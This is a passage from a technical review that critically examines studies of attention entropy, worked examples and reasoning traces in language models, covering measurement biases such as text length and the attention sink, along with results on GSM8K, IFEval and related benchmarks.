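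The models received each question with its answer, so they did not have to solve anything. In one condition, the question was followed by the dataset's step-by-step solution. In the other, it was followed by "The answer is" and the correct number. The researchers computed one normalized entropy value per head for each problem and averaged it over the test set.

In their bar charts, which show each head separately, Qwen2-7B had lower entropy on the texts with steps than on those without, and Qwen2-Math-7B had lower entropy than Qwen2-7B on the texts with steps. They conclude that each token in real reasoning text depends on fewer earlier tokens, and that training on such text makes attention more concentrated.

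The first comparison has a serious problem, which comes from the definition of the measure. For each head, it is

Ent = minimum over i ≥ 2 of H(row i) / log i,

where i is the position of a token in the text. The minimum lets a single sharply focused row decide a head's value for the whole problem, and the texts with worked solutions have more rows.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a question has 60 tokens, the bare answer adds 8 and a worked solution adds 120. Suppose also that one row in a hundred is sharply focused, whatever the text. The chance of at least one such row is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁸, or 50%, with the bare answer and 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84%, with the solution. Averaged over many problems, the head would have a lower entropy with steps even though its typical row was no more focused. (These numbers are invented, and neighboring rows in a real model are not independent,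 but the direction of the bias is the same.)

Dividing by log i adds to the bias, because it favors later positions for heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens. Length matters much less in the parity experiments. With 30 bits and three secret positions, the steps lengthen the text only from 32 tokens to 34, and the length doesn't change within a training run.

The causal mask makes the question's attention rows identical in both conditions. Any difference must come from the text that follows, which is a short sentence in one condition and a full solution in the other. The comparison therefore can't show that reasoning steps change how the model processes the question. It also doesn't show what the focused rows attend to, which could be a number in the question, the previous step or the attention sink.

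The definition does not remove the sink, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token at even one position counts as highly focused. If this already happens in the question, the head gets a similar low value in both conditions, and the measure can miss a real change at other positions. If it first happens in the solution, the reasoning appears to have focused the head.

The charts also can't show that any particular head became more focused, only that the entropy values in a layer are lower overall. According to the appendix, the researchers sorted the heads within each layer by entropy separately for each condition, so neighboring bars can belong to different heads.

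The test also used reasoning taken from GSM8K's solutions instead of having the model generate its own. A transformer computes the same attention rows for a given text whether it generated the text or was given it. But GSM8K's solutions are short and correct, while a model's own reasoning may contain mistakes, repetitions and fresh starts. Both texts also contained the correct answer, so the test can't show whether entropy is related to success.

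The comparison between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B is more convincing. Both models read the same texts with reasoning steps, so length can't explain the difference between them, though a stronger attention sink in the math model could. The math model's extra training also covered a large body of mathematical text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on worked reasoning from the effect of training on mathematics in general.

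None of these problems affects the parity results. When each step of a task needs one earlier token, training on the steps lets a transformer learn from far fewer examples, and the heads that fetch the bits develop very concentrated attention. For prompting an already trained model, the GSM8K comparison is suggestive at best. A stronger test would compare the attention row just before the final number in both conditions and control for length and the attention sink.

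### Lower entropy in some models than in others

Several other studies link concentrated attention to better reasoning, but most of them compare models, and differences between models can have many causes.

In an early study, *Enhancing Knowledge Distillation for LLMs with Response-Priming Prompting*, Goyal, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on solutions written by the 405-billion-parameter version, using different prompts to get the solutions. The most accurate copy solved 55% more GSM8K problems than one trained on unprompted solutions. It also had the lowest attention entropy in the last layers. From about the 20th layer on, more accurate models mostly had lower entropy. The exception was a copy trained on solutions that the large model had been told to check. Its entropy was almost as low as the best copy's, but it was much less accurate.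 The attention values came from a single prompt, and no comparison isolated the effect of having reasoning in the text.

In *S3*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten reasoning traces without losing accuracy. They studied pairs of Qwen3 models in which one model had been trained to produce long traces, and split the difference between the two models' parameters into two parts. One part lies along directions that the non-thinking model's weight matrices already use, and the other lies outside them. They created two new variants by adding each part separately to the non-thinking model. For the 4-billion-parameter pair, they measured mean attention entropy in the last four layers on seven sets of math problems. Lengths and accuracies are averages over five of these sets.

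| Model | Attention entropy (nats) | Response length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking model plus the outside part | 0.861 | 15,071 | 70.2% |
| Non-thinking model | 0.873 | 8,280 | 54.1% |
| Thinking model | 0.878 | 20,269 | 70.3% |
| Non-thinking model plus the inside part | 0.886 | 8,891 | 58.6% |

The variant with the outside part is as accurate as the thinking model, but its responses are about a quarter shorter and its entropy is slightly lower. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that diffuse attention makes a model reason longer. The other two rows don't fit this explanation. The variant with the highest entropy has the second-shortest responses, although the paper's text describes its traces as the longest. The non-thinking model has higher entropy than the variant with the outside part, but its responses are only about half as long.

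The table also doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. The "non-thinking" model writes more than 8,000 tokens per problem, so it reasons at length too. If anything, the thinking model's attention is slightly more spread out than the non-thinking model's on six of the seven problem sets. The differences are small, at most 0.025 nats on average, and the formula includes the attention sink. If the researchers measured each model on its own responses, differences in length would also affect the result.

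Ma and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that pretraining has already brought attention entropy close to a minimum along the directions in use. If so, changes along those directions can only raise entropy, while changes outside them can lower it. They support this by showing that almost all of the drop in Pythia-1.4B's entropy happened in the first 2% of training. But Papamichalis and Ruane traced most of the drop in this model, among others, to the growing sink, so pretraining may have focused attention on useful text less than the total drop suggests.

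### Heads that stay undecided

Ma and colleagues cite *Where CoT Reasoning Commits* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) among works on attention entropy and reasoning, but the paper measures a different kind of entropy. Zhang and colleagues had models reason about multiple-choice questions. At each token of the reasoning, they calculated how strongly each head's output favored each answer letter, converted these scores into probabilities, and computed the entropy of those probabilities. A head has low entropy by this measure if its output clearly favors one letter, however widely its attention is spread.

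Some heads favored one letter throughout the reasoning ("decided" heads), and others never settled on one ("undecided" heads). The researchers then trained 30 heads of one type while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For Llama-2-7B-chat on one benchmark, training undecided heads raised accuracy from 54.2% to 69.6%, close to the 70.9% from training the whole model. Training 30 decided heads gave 65.9%, and training 30 random heads gave 66.4%. Undecided heads were also the best choice in the other five combinations of model and benchmark, though sometimes by a small margin. With Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, they reached 84.9%, against 84.5% for random heads.

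This is evidence that undecided heads are useful to train. They may not affect the answer before training, since a head can be undecided because it does something unrelated to answer letters. All the measurements come from models writing out reasoning, so there is no comparison with direct answers. The result still counts against treating low entropy of any kind as a general sign of good reasoning.

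### Predicting when reasoning will help

Cho and colleagues compared models' accuracy with and without reasoning, but not their attention entropy. They used the entropy of a model's initial attention to an image to predict whether reasoning would help it find an object. When an image where reasoning helped was paired with one where it hurt, attention entropy was higher for the image where it helped in 87% of pairs.

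The measurement avoids some of the problems of the GSM8K test. All images had the same number of tokens, so length could not affect the results. Computing entropy for each head before averaging, instead of after, gave nearly the same results. The relationship also held after controlling for object size.

However, part of this relationship follows from how well the model does without reasoning. If it already locates an object almost perfectly, reasoning can easily worsen the result but can hardly improve it, and the reverse is true if it has missed the object completely. Entropy could therefore predict the benefit of reasoning simply because it indicates how hard an image is.

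Entropy is still useful for deciding when the model should reason. On the test set, the model scored 64.0 when it reasoned only if entropy exceeded a threshold, compared with 60.7 when it always reasoned and 58.0 when it always answered directly. A score of 100 means perfect overlap with the correct region. Cho and colleagues also examined 165 cases in which the model was right without reasoning and wrong with it. In half of them, the model drifted to the wrong object while reasoning about positions. They describe the reasoning in such cases as diluting the model's focus, but they did not measure attention after the reasoning.

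For some images, attention was sharply concentrated on the wrong region from the start. Entropy was low, so the method skipped the reasoning and the model answered incorrectly. Forcing the model to reason did not help in these cases.

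## Do worked examples focus the model on the question or distract it?

A worked example puts reasoning about another problem before the question, so tokens in the question can attend to it, as can every token the model generates later. This means it can affect how the model processes the question, unlike the solutions in Wen and colleagues' test on math problems. It could help the model pick out the parts of the question that matter, or it could distract it with numbers and phrases from the other problem.

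### Lower saliency for the important words

*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether worked reasoning makes a model focus on the right words. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL, answered 50 questions of each of four types: GSM8K word problems, CommonsenseQA questions, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after two people each flip it or leave it alone.

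Each prompt began with eight example questions, either with answers alone or with a short explanation before each answer. The researchers marked by hand the relevant words in every test question, such as the numbers in a math problem. They used four methods to compute saliency scores for these words at the point where the model gave its answer. One adds up the sizes of the gradients for a token's vector, and another multiplies the gradients by the vector. The other two apply the same calculations to the gap between the model's answer and an alternative, such as "negative" instead of "positive".

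Wu and colleagues expected the explanations to raise the scores of the relevant words, but in GPT-J the scores fell for all four types of question and with all four methods. They attribute the drop to the model having to spread its attention over more tokens, because the examples are longer and the model also writes its own explanation.

Dilution is plausible, but adding tokens doesn't automatically lower the saliency scores of the others, because these scores have no fixed total as attention weights do. Another possibility is that the model uses the question to write its explanation and then takes the answer from the explanation. The gradient calculation treats the explanation as fixed text, so it doesn't measure this indirect effect. For one movie review, the word "positively" in GPT-J's own explanation stood out under two of the methods, which fits this account.

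The scores also varied less when the examples included explanations. When the researchers reworded the math problems without changing their meaning, the scores of the relevant words changed a lot with answer-only examples but little with explained ones. The coin puzzles gave the same result, except in GPT-Neo. They also had the models answer five questions of each type 20 times with some randomness, and the scores mostly varied less with explanations.

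Some of this steadiness may only reflect the lower scores. If rewording moves a score from 10 to 8 in one condition and from 1 to 0.8 in the other, the second change looks much smaller, although both are 20% drops. The plots show absolute scores, so they can't separate real steadiness from the effect of lower scores.

The models were also too small to gain much from worked reasoning. GPT-J solved one of the 50 math problems with answer-only examples and two with explained ones, so nearly all its saliency scores for math come from problems it got wrong. It did improve on the movie reviews, from 25 correct to 32, and the relevant words' saliency scores fell there too, so lower saliency for these words is compatible with better answers.

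### A number copied from an example

Distraction is easier to recognize when a model uses a detail that appears only in the example. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) opens with such a case. A worked example about jars of quarters contained the number 160. While solving a different GSM8K problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote "each jar can hold 160 quarters" in its reasoning and got the answer wrong.

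Yan and colleagues measured saliency at every generated token, because an example can affect the answer by changing the reasoning before it. In each layer, they multiplied the attention weights by their gradients, summed the results across heads and took the absolute value. The token "160" in the example strongly influenced the model's output, although it had received little information from other tokens in earlier layers. The researchers concluded that such a token keeps its own meaning but carries little of its context. In two cases with correct answers, the influential example tokens had first received information from the surrounding text.

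To find more errors of this kind, the researchers ran the model on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems 45 times, each time with a different worked example. They selected the 347 problems that the model solved in more than 90% of the runs but not all, and paired each with an example that had led to a wrong answer. They sorted 180 of these errors by hand and looked more closely at about ten of each type.

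| Type of error | Cases | Closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Information copied from the example | 17 | Isolated example tokens influenced the error in all 10 cases |
| Wrong calculation | 41 | The same in 17 cases, apparently out of 20 for this type and the next |
| Wrong reasoning step | 57 | See above |
| Endless repetition | 65 | Such tokens had little effect in 80% of cases |

From these counts, Yan and colleagues estimate that distraction caused about 60% of the errors. The arithmetic is reasonable. If distraction caused all 17 copying errors and 85% of the 98 calculation and reasoning errors, it caused about 100 of the 180 errors, or 56%. Adding a fifth of the repetitions raises the share to 63%.

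But the estimate is based on about 40 closely inspected cases, and it applies only to errors on problems that the model almost always solves, not to the much larger number of errors on harder problems. The researchers also don't report how often isolated tokens influence the output when the answer is correct, so it is unclear how much more common this influence is in errors.

Some of the copying happened after the model had finished reasoning. In one case, the model correctly calculated that four schools had sent 48 people to a basketball tournament. It then added the last sentence of the worked example, which said that two writers needed 39 months for their books. A scoring program that takes the last number in a response would record 39 as the answer.

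### Blocking attention to isolated tokens

Yan and colleagues' remedy, few-shot attention intervention, finds isolated tokens in the examples and keeps them from influencing the output directly. It uses attention weights instead of saliency scores, because computing gradients at every step would be slow. In each layer, it works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads.
2. For each example token, look up the average weight that the token gives to itself. A high value suggests that it has gathered little from other tokens.
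3. Compare this value with a threshold of λ/i, where i is the token's position within its example. The main experiments use λ = 1, so the threshold is roughly the weight that the token would give itself if it attended evenly to the example so far.
4. If the value is above the threshold, set the attention from the token being generated to this example token to zero in every head. The first token of the prompt is exempt, because it is the attention sink.

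If "160" is the 40th token of its example, its threshold is 1/40, or 0.025. The method blocks the token if its attention weight on itself is 0.10, but not if the weight is 0.01.

The attention sink makes this test less reliable because the method counts attention to the sink as information from the surrounding text. A token that gives 0.90 of its weight to the sink and 0.01 to itself gathers almost nothing from that text, but the test classes it as well connected because its attention to itself is below the threshold.

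With four worked examples in the prompt, blocking changed accuracy (in percent) as follows:

| Questions | Llama-3-8B | With blocking | Llama-3-70B | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 40.94 | 46.85 | 66.14 | 66.53 |
| GSM8K | 70.32 | 71.24 | 91.28 | 91.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.17 | 74.28 | 77.31 | 78.62 |
| Working out dates | 64.00 | 65.60 | 87.60 | 88.00 |
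| Plausibility of sports sentences | 95.60 | 96.00 | 97.20 | 98.00 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 58.67 | 62.00 | 84.00 | 85.33 |

The AQuA test has only 254 questions, so the smaller model's gain of 5.91 points is 15 questions, and the larger model's gain is one question. GPT-Neo gained more on AQuA, going from 22.83% to 36.22%, but it started close to the 20% expected from guessing.

A separate set of GSM8K runs is more convincing because the gains are consistent. Yan and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B with one, two, four or six examples, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question. Blocking raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. The average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 1.8 points. Gains were somewhat larger with similar examples than with random ones, which makes sense if details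 from a similar problem are easier to mix up with the question.

It is less clear that the gains come from blocking the right tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the method blocked about 16% of the example tokens, most often equals signs and the brackets that GSM8K's solutions put around calculations. It blocked numbers such as "160" much less often. Yan and colleagues did not try blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so the gains could come from weakening attention to the examples in general.

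They also tried blocking all attention from generated tokens to the example. This corrected many of the 347 selected errors, but the model did considerably worse on the 146 problems that it had solved with all 45 examples. It also more often gave an answer without reasoning first. An example also shows that reasoning should come before the answer, and the model partly lost this cue when it could no longer attend to the example. Blocking only the isolated tokens had almost no effect on the 146 problems or on how often the model reasoned first.

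The results on the 347 selected errors are weak evidence by themselves, because the model had failed on all of them and any change to its computation could only raise accuracy. The results on the 146 cases it had solved are more informative, because accuracy there could only fall and the selective method still preserved nearly all the correct answers.

### Strengthening attention to the right rule

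Blocking is based on the assumption that some attention is harmful. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, mainly try to strengthen useful attention. They use logic problems that list numbered facts and rules, such as "If something is round then it is red" (Rule 14), and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The worked examples in their prompts are partly symbolic, and each step names the rule it uses. In a long solution, the label "Rule14" can be far from the text of the rule.

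Three types of attention head have been described in Qwen3-8B's last layer, based on one solution to one problem. In anchor heads, each token attends mostly to itself. In aggregation heads, many later tokens attend to a newly derived fact. In copy heads, each token in a passage attends to the matching token in an earlier version of that passage.

The intervention selects anchor and copy heads by how strongly their attention forms diagonal lines. These make up 7% to 20% of all heads. In them, it strengthens attention from each rule's label to that rule's text and blocks attention from the label to the text of other rules. It does this only while the model processes the prompt. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on the ProofWriter problems rose from 79.67% to 82.50%, a gain of 17 questions out of 600. OLMo-2-32B gained 2.5 points on the same problems, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gained nothing.

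Yan and colleagues consider an example token that attends mostly to itself a likely source of distraction, while Nguyen and colleagues think such attention helps the model retain facts. Both could be right, since retaining a fact helps if it belongs to the current problem and hurts if it belongs to another. A high self-attention weight doesn't indicate which problem the fact belongs to.

The choice of heads may also matter less than their labels suggest. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, adjusting the aggregation heads or all heads also raised accuracy. The experiment shows that changing attention can improve answers, but it does not show whether the worked examples had focused or distracted the model, because they were present both with and without the intervention.

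### Similar accuracy, different answers

Average accuracy can hide most of the effect of a worked example. In Yan and colleagues' 45 runs, accuracy averaged 67.7%, and the best and worst examples differed by only 4.02 percentage points. But the model solved only 146 problems in every run and failed only 52 in every run. It solved the other 1,121, or 85% of the test set, in some runs but not others. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

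The 85% overstates how strongly examples affect a typical problem. If the model gets a problem wrong with only one example in a hundred, it still has a 36% chance of at least one error in 45 runs. Each of the 347 problems the researchers selected went wrong in at most four runs. But for 276 problems, about a fifth of the test set, the success rate was between 30% and 70%, so the choice of example often decided whether the model was right.

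*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples and found a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same questions. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong.

This could be focus and distraction cancelling out, or it could be sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. If it is sensitivity to wording, changing a few irrelevant words might alter almost as many answers. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the effect of different examples with the effect of trivial edits to the same example.

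### Altered examples with almost the same attention

If models take details from worked examples, changing those details should matter. In *Text and Patterns* (2022), Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed one aspect of the examples at a time and measured how many problems each model solved. Their main model was Google's PaLM-62B, which has 62 billion parameters. On GSM8K, its results were:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Problems solved |
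|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.4% |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7% |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% |
| Reasoning without equations | 21.5% |
| Different people and objects in the reasoning than in its question | 16.6% |
| Equations without words | 10.0% |

The exact numbers in the examples hardly mattered, but the combination of words and equations did. PaLM can't copy "160" from an example that has Greek letters in place of numbers, so if such copying had caused many errors, the letters should have raised accuracy noticeably. They didn't, which suggests that copying caused few errors, although the letters may have done some harm that hid a small benefit. Factual content mattered more when the task was to judge whether sentences about sports were plausible. Examples with false reasoning lowered accuracy on that task from 94% to roughly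 the level of guessing.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also compared the attention that the example tokens received when the prompt used normal numbers and when it used Greek letters. The two patterns looked nearly identical, which they took as a sign that the model processes both prompts in much the same way. They could do this only for PaLM, because they had no access to the attention weights of the other models, GPT-3 and Codex.

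However, their measure would miss many differences. They set all but the ten largest attention values to zero, then recorded the highest weight that each example token received from any token in the test question, the model's reasoning or its answer. A single high weight could therefore determine a token's score, and a change in its usual weight could go unnoticed. For the main plots, they averaged over heads and layers and showed one randomly chosen question per task. They also plotted individual layers.

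On a task about dates, attention looked nearly identical even though the altered examples lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 36.6%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). On GSM8K, accuracy hardly changed, but the model often solved different problems with each prompt. The agreement score was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Similar attention weights can therefore produce different answers. One reason is that a Greek letter and a number have different value vectors, so attending to them equally still passes different information to the rest of the model.

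### Do newer models still use the examples?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether worked examples still help stronger models with math. Their models included Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, several versions of Llama 3, and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. They compared prompts with and without examples, and every prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

The researchers first found a flaw in common scoring software, which took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a special box, as the prompt requested, and the software sometimes picked up a different number. Worked examples raised scores by making the answers easier for the software to read. After the researchers corrected the flaw, the stronger models did at least as well without examples as with eight in most tests. Llama-3.2-1B and the two older models still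 gained significantly from examples.

Example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, usually worked better than ordinary examples. But they only occasionally beat having no examples, as when Qwen2.5-72B received six Qwen2.5-Max solutions for competition problems. Replacing half of the example tokens with "XXX" did not significantly reduce accuracy in most settings.

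Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples, and they support this with attention maps. The main map shows one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B on one GSM8K problem. Other maps show averages over the heads in every layer. The regions for the examples are mostly blue, which indicates low attention.

The colors are hard to interpret because they show the logarithm of each weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A weight a gets a value of about 1 + (log a)/15, so the middle of the scale corresponds to a weight of only 0.00055. If 1,000 example tokens each had that weight, they would receive 55% of the row's total weight. To show that the model ignores the examples, the researchers would need to report the examples' segment share. The experiment with damaged examples is better evidence, but it only shows that their content matters little for average accuracy.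 Llama-3.1-8B still changed 183 answers, so examples can affect individual problems.

More recent studies confirm that worked examples often don't help capable models, and some find that they make them less accurate. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects math performance, reports that instruction-tuned models solved an average of 74.9% of GSM8K problems with eight worked examples and 80.9% without any. The paper suggests this is because simple examples restrict how the models reason.

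*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) finds that worked examples taken from datasets significantly lower the accuracy of models that specialize in reasoning. The most advanced of these models did worse even with model-generated examples than with no examples. The paper describes a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show the model how to structure its reasoning, but the model also has to process more text and adapt to the examples' style and format. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance and is still distracted. This kind of distraction is broader than copying a number, and blocking a few isolated tokens may not remove it.

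Distracting content in the examples seems to affect stronger models less. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting material to worked examples of logic problems and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and answers correct. On the hard problems, accuracy dropped by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their normal results. This fits the small gains that Yan and colleagues got from blocking tokens in Llama-3-70B, since blocking tokens can't help much if the model is rarely distracted.

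Strong models do still use examples on some tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests three recent commercial models on puzzles in which words stand for the points of a graph and the model has to predict the word two steps to the right. The models were instructed to answer without an explanation. Stronger models gained substantially from examples, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. Examples probably help more here than in school math because the models already know school math, while the graph puzzles are unfamiliar and the examples show what the task requires.

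## Does writing out reasoning draw attention away from the instructions?

A model's reasoning trace comes between the instructions and the answer, so an instruction that applies to the answer, such as "use no commas", may be hundreds of tokens back by the time the model starts answering. The trace is about the task at hand, unlike worked examples, which can distract a model with details from another problem. It could therefore remind the model of the instruction or make it easier to overlook. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models follow instructions less well after reasoning, and they attribute at least part of the loss to reduced attention to the instructions. The loss is well documented, though small in some strong models. The explanation is much less certain, because the paper's measure of attention falls whenever the text gets longer.

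### More broken instructions after reasoning

Li and colleagues used two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 more complicated instructions, whose constraints can depend on each other. If a model fails one constraint, it also fails those that depend on it. Each model answered once directly and once after being asked to think step by step about the constraints. The scores are percentages of constraints satisfied.

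| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
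| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

The researchers report that, with reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval (all but Mixtral) and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. Their full table lists only 13 models, 12 of which did worse on IFEval.

Models with built-in reasoning scored only slightly lower on IFEval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower with its thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, although R1 was also trained differently. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) points out that small changes in the total score can hide larger losses on particular constraints.

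Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements. For example, one prompt asked for a cover letter ending with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a period when it answered directly, but left it out after noting in its reasoning that nothing could follow the number. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added a helpful explanation or translation that broke a rule.

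The two detailed examples of harm are less clear. In one, the model had to repeat a request and avoid commas, but the sentence asking for the repetition contained a comma. The direct answer left that sentence out and passed both checks. The answer with reasoning copied it and failed the comma check. In the other, the model wrote an Italian haiku that met every constraint but failed because its reasoning contained commas. The paper describes its scores as based on the answer, so it is unclear how often the reasoning text counted against a model. In both cases, the model mentioned the ban on commas in its reasoning, so it had not simply lost track of it.

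### Constraint attention

To test whether reasoning reduces attention to the instructions, Li and colleagues define a measure called constraint attention:

1. GPT-4o marks the words in the prompt that state each constraint. Let C be the set of tokens in these words.
2. For each generated token t and each layer l, average the attention rows of all heads. This gives one weight, aⱼ, for each visible token j.
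3. Average the weights of the constraint tokens: α(l, t) = (1/|C|) Σ aⱼ, where the sum covers the tokens in C.
4. Average α(l, t) over all tokens of the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. Call the result β(l).
5. Subtract the value with reasoning from the value without it: Δβ(l) = β(l, direct) − β(l, reasoning).

A positive Δβ means that the average constraint token received less attention during the answer when the model reasoned first. Δβ was positive in most cases. The drop was larger on average when reasoning lowered the score than when it raised it, particularly in the early and middle layers. When reasoning raised the score, attention to the constraints often rose as the answer began.

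The attention plots cover only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, two of the smallest models in the study. They can't show whether attention also explains the losses of Llama-3-8B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A drop without a change in preference

Step 3 corrects for the number of constraint tokens but not for the number of other tokens. If a model attends evenly to 100 visible tokens, each constraint token has a weight of 1/100. If the model first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, that weight falls to 1/600. Constraint attention drops by 83%, even though the model still gives constraint tokens the same weight as any other token.

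The measure, like a segment share, can fall while attention to the constraints rises relative to the even-attention baseline. Multiplying each weight by the number of visible tokens would reveal such a rise. The formula also doesn't remove the attention sink, so more attention to the sink could lower constraint attention.

Every trace adds tokens, so added length alone doesn't obviously explain why attention to the constraints dropped more when reasoning lowered the score. The difference could come from how the cases are selected. Reasoning can lower a score only if the direct answer satisfied at least one constraint, and can raise it only if the direct answer broke one. If direct answers succeed more often when constraint attention is high, the cases where reasoning lowered the score start with more attention to lose. Their drops would also be larger if their prompts were shorter. If attention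 is spread evenly across tokens, adding 500 tokens lowers the weight per token by 0.018 for a 50-token prompt, but by only 0.004 for a 200-token prompt.

If dilution caused the failures, longer traces should lower scores more. Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between trace length and the change in score ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. For the two models in the attention plots, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

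This is weaker evidence against dilution than it seems, because most of the drop in attention weight comes from the first few hundred tokens. In the even-attention example, 500 tokens of reasoning lower the weight by 0.0083, and another 500 lower it by only 0.0008 more. Prompts that lead to long traces may also differ in difficulty. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was made to extend its reasoning two to eight times. The model followed instructions less well as its reasoning grew longer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning improved compliance but modestly reduced problem-solving accuracy. That fits the idea that distance from the instruction matters, although forcing a model to continue also changes what it writes.

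A remedy that Li and colleagues tried is also evidence against length as the main cause. They gave the model its reasoning and answer along with the original instruction, and asked it to check every constraint and revise the answer if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it had scored without reasoning, even though the model now had more text to process. But the check lowered the scores of the two smallest Llama and Qwen models on IFEval and those of most models on ComplexBench.

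Constraint attention also leaves out attention to any copy of the instruction in the reasoning trace. If a model writes "I should avoid using commas" in its reasoning, it can attend to that sentence instead of the prompt when it answers. Measured attention to the instruction then falls even though the instruction still affects the answer. To find out whether reasoning draws attention away from instructions, researchers would have to include such copies in the count, compare traces with unrelated text of the same length, and change attention to the constraints directly.

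### Too much attention to the constraints

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, studied the opposite problem, in which constraints interfere with the task. They took problems that a model had solved and added to each one five constraints, such as on length or method, drawn from what the model's correct solution already satisfied. The model then had to solve the problems again.

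Even these constraints led to errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems again, averaged over math, questions that require several facts, and programming. Many models with about 30 to 70 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82% again. In one case, where the added constraints included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal", Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. Longer prompts alone did less harm. When the researchers padded math problems to the same length without adding constraints, six models solved 93% to 98% of them again, compared with 87% to 91% with constraints.

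Their attention score, unlike that of Li and colleagues, corrects for the constraints' share of the text. For each head and each generated token, it uses the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least half of the attention. The score is

(constraint tokens in the set / all tokens in the set) ÷ (constraint tokens in the text / all visible tokens).

If 3 of the 10 most-attended tokens belong to constraints, and constraints make up 60 of the 300 visible tokens, the score is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Constraint tokens are then 1.5 times as common among the most-attended tokens as among all visible tokens. The researchers averaged this score over all heads in the last four layers.

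On math problems, across seven models, Qi and colleagues found that failed attempts had higher scores for attention to the constraints than successful ones at most points in the response, and the gap widened towards the end. Li and colleagues instead linked failure to less attention. The two results are compatible because Qi and colleagues counted wrong solutions as failures, while Li and colleagues counted broken instructions. A model could plausibly attend too much to the constraints to solve the problem, or too little to obey them. Qi and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without reasoning, so their result isn't evidence for or against the idea that writing out reasoning reduces attention to the instructions.

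The correction creates a bias of its own, much as dividing entropy by log n does. Suppose the head in the example keeps attending to the same 10 tokens while the text grows from 300 to 1,200 tokens. The constraints' share of the text falls from 0.2 to 0.05, so the score rises from 1.5 to 6 with no change in what the head attends to. This may partly explain why the scores of both successful and failed attempts rose during the response. The sink also affects the score. In a row where it holds more than half of the attention, the set contains only the sink and the score is 0, however the rest of the attention is distributed. A higher score could therefore mean that the sink is smaller. A model may also attend more to the constraints because it is already having difficulty, in which case the difficulty would cause the extra attention rather than result from it.

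### Strengthening the influence of the prompt

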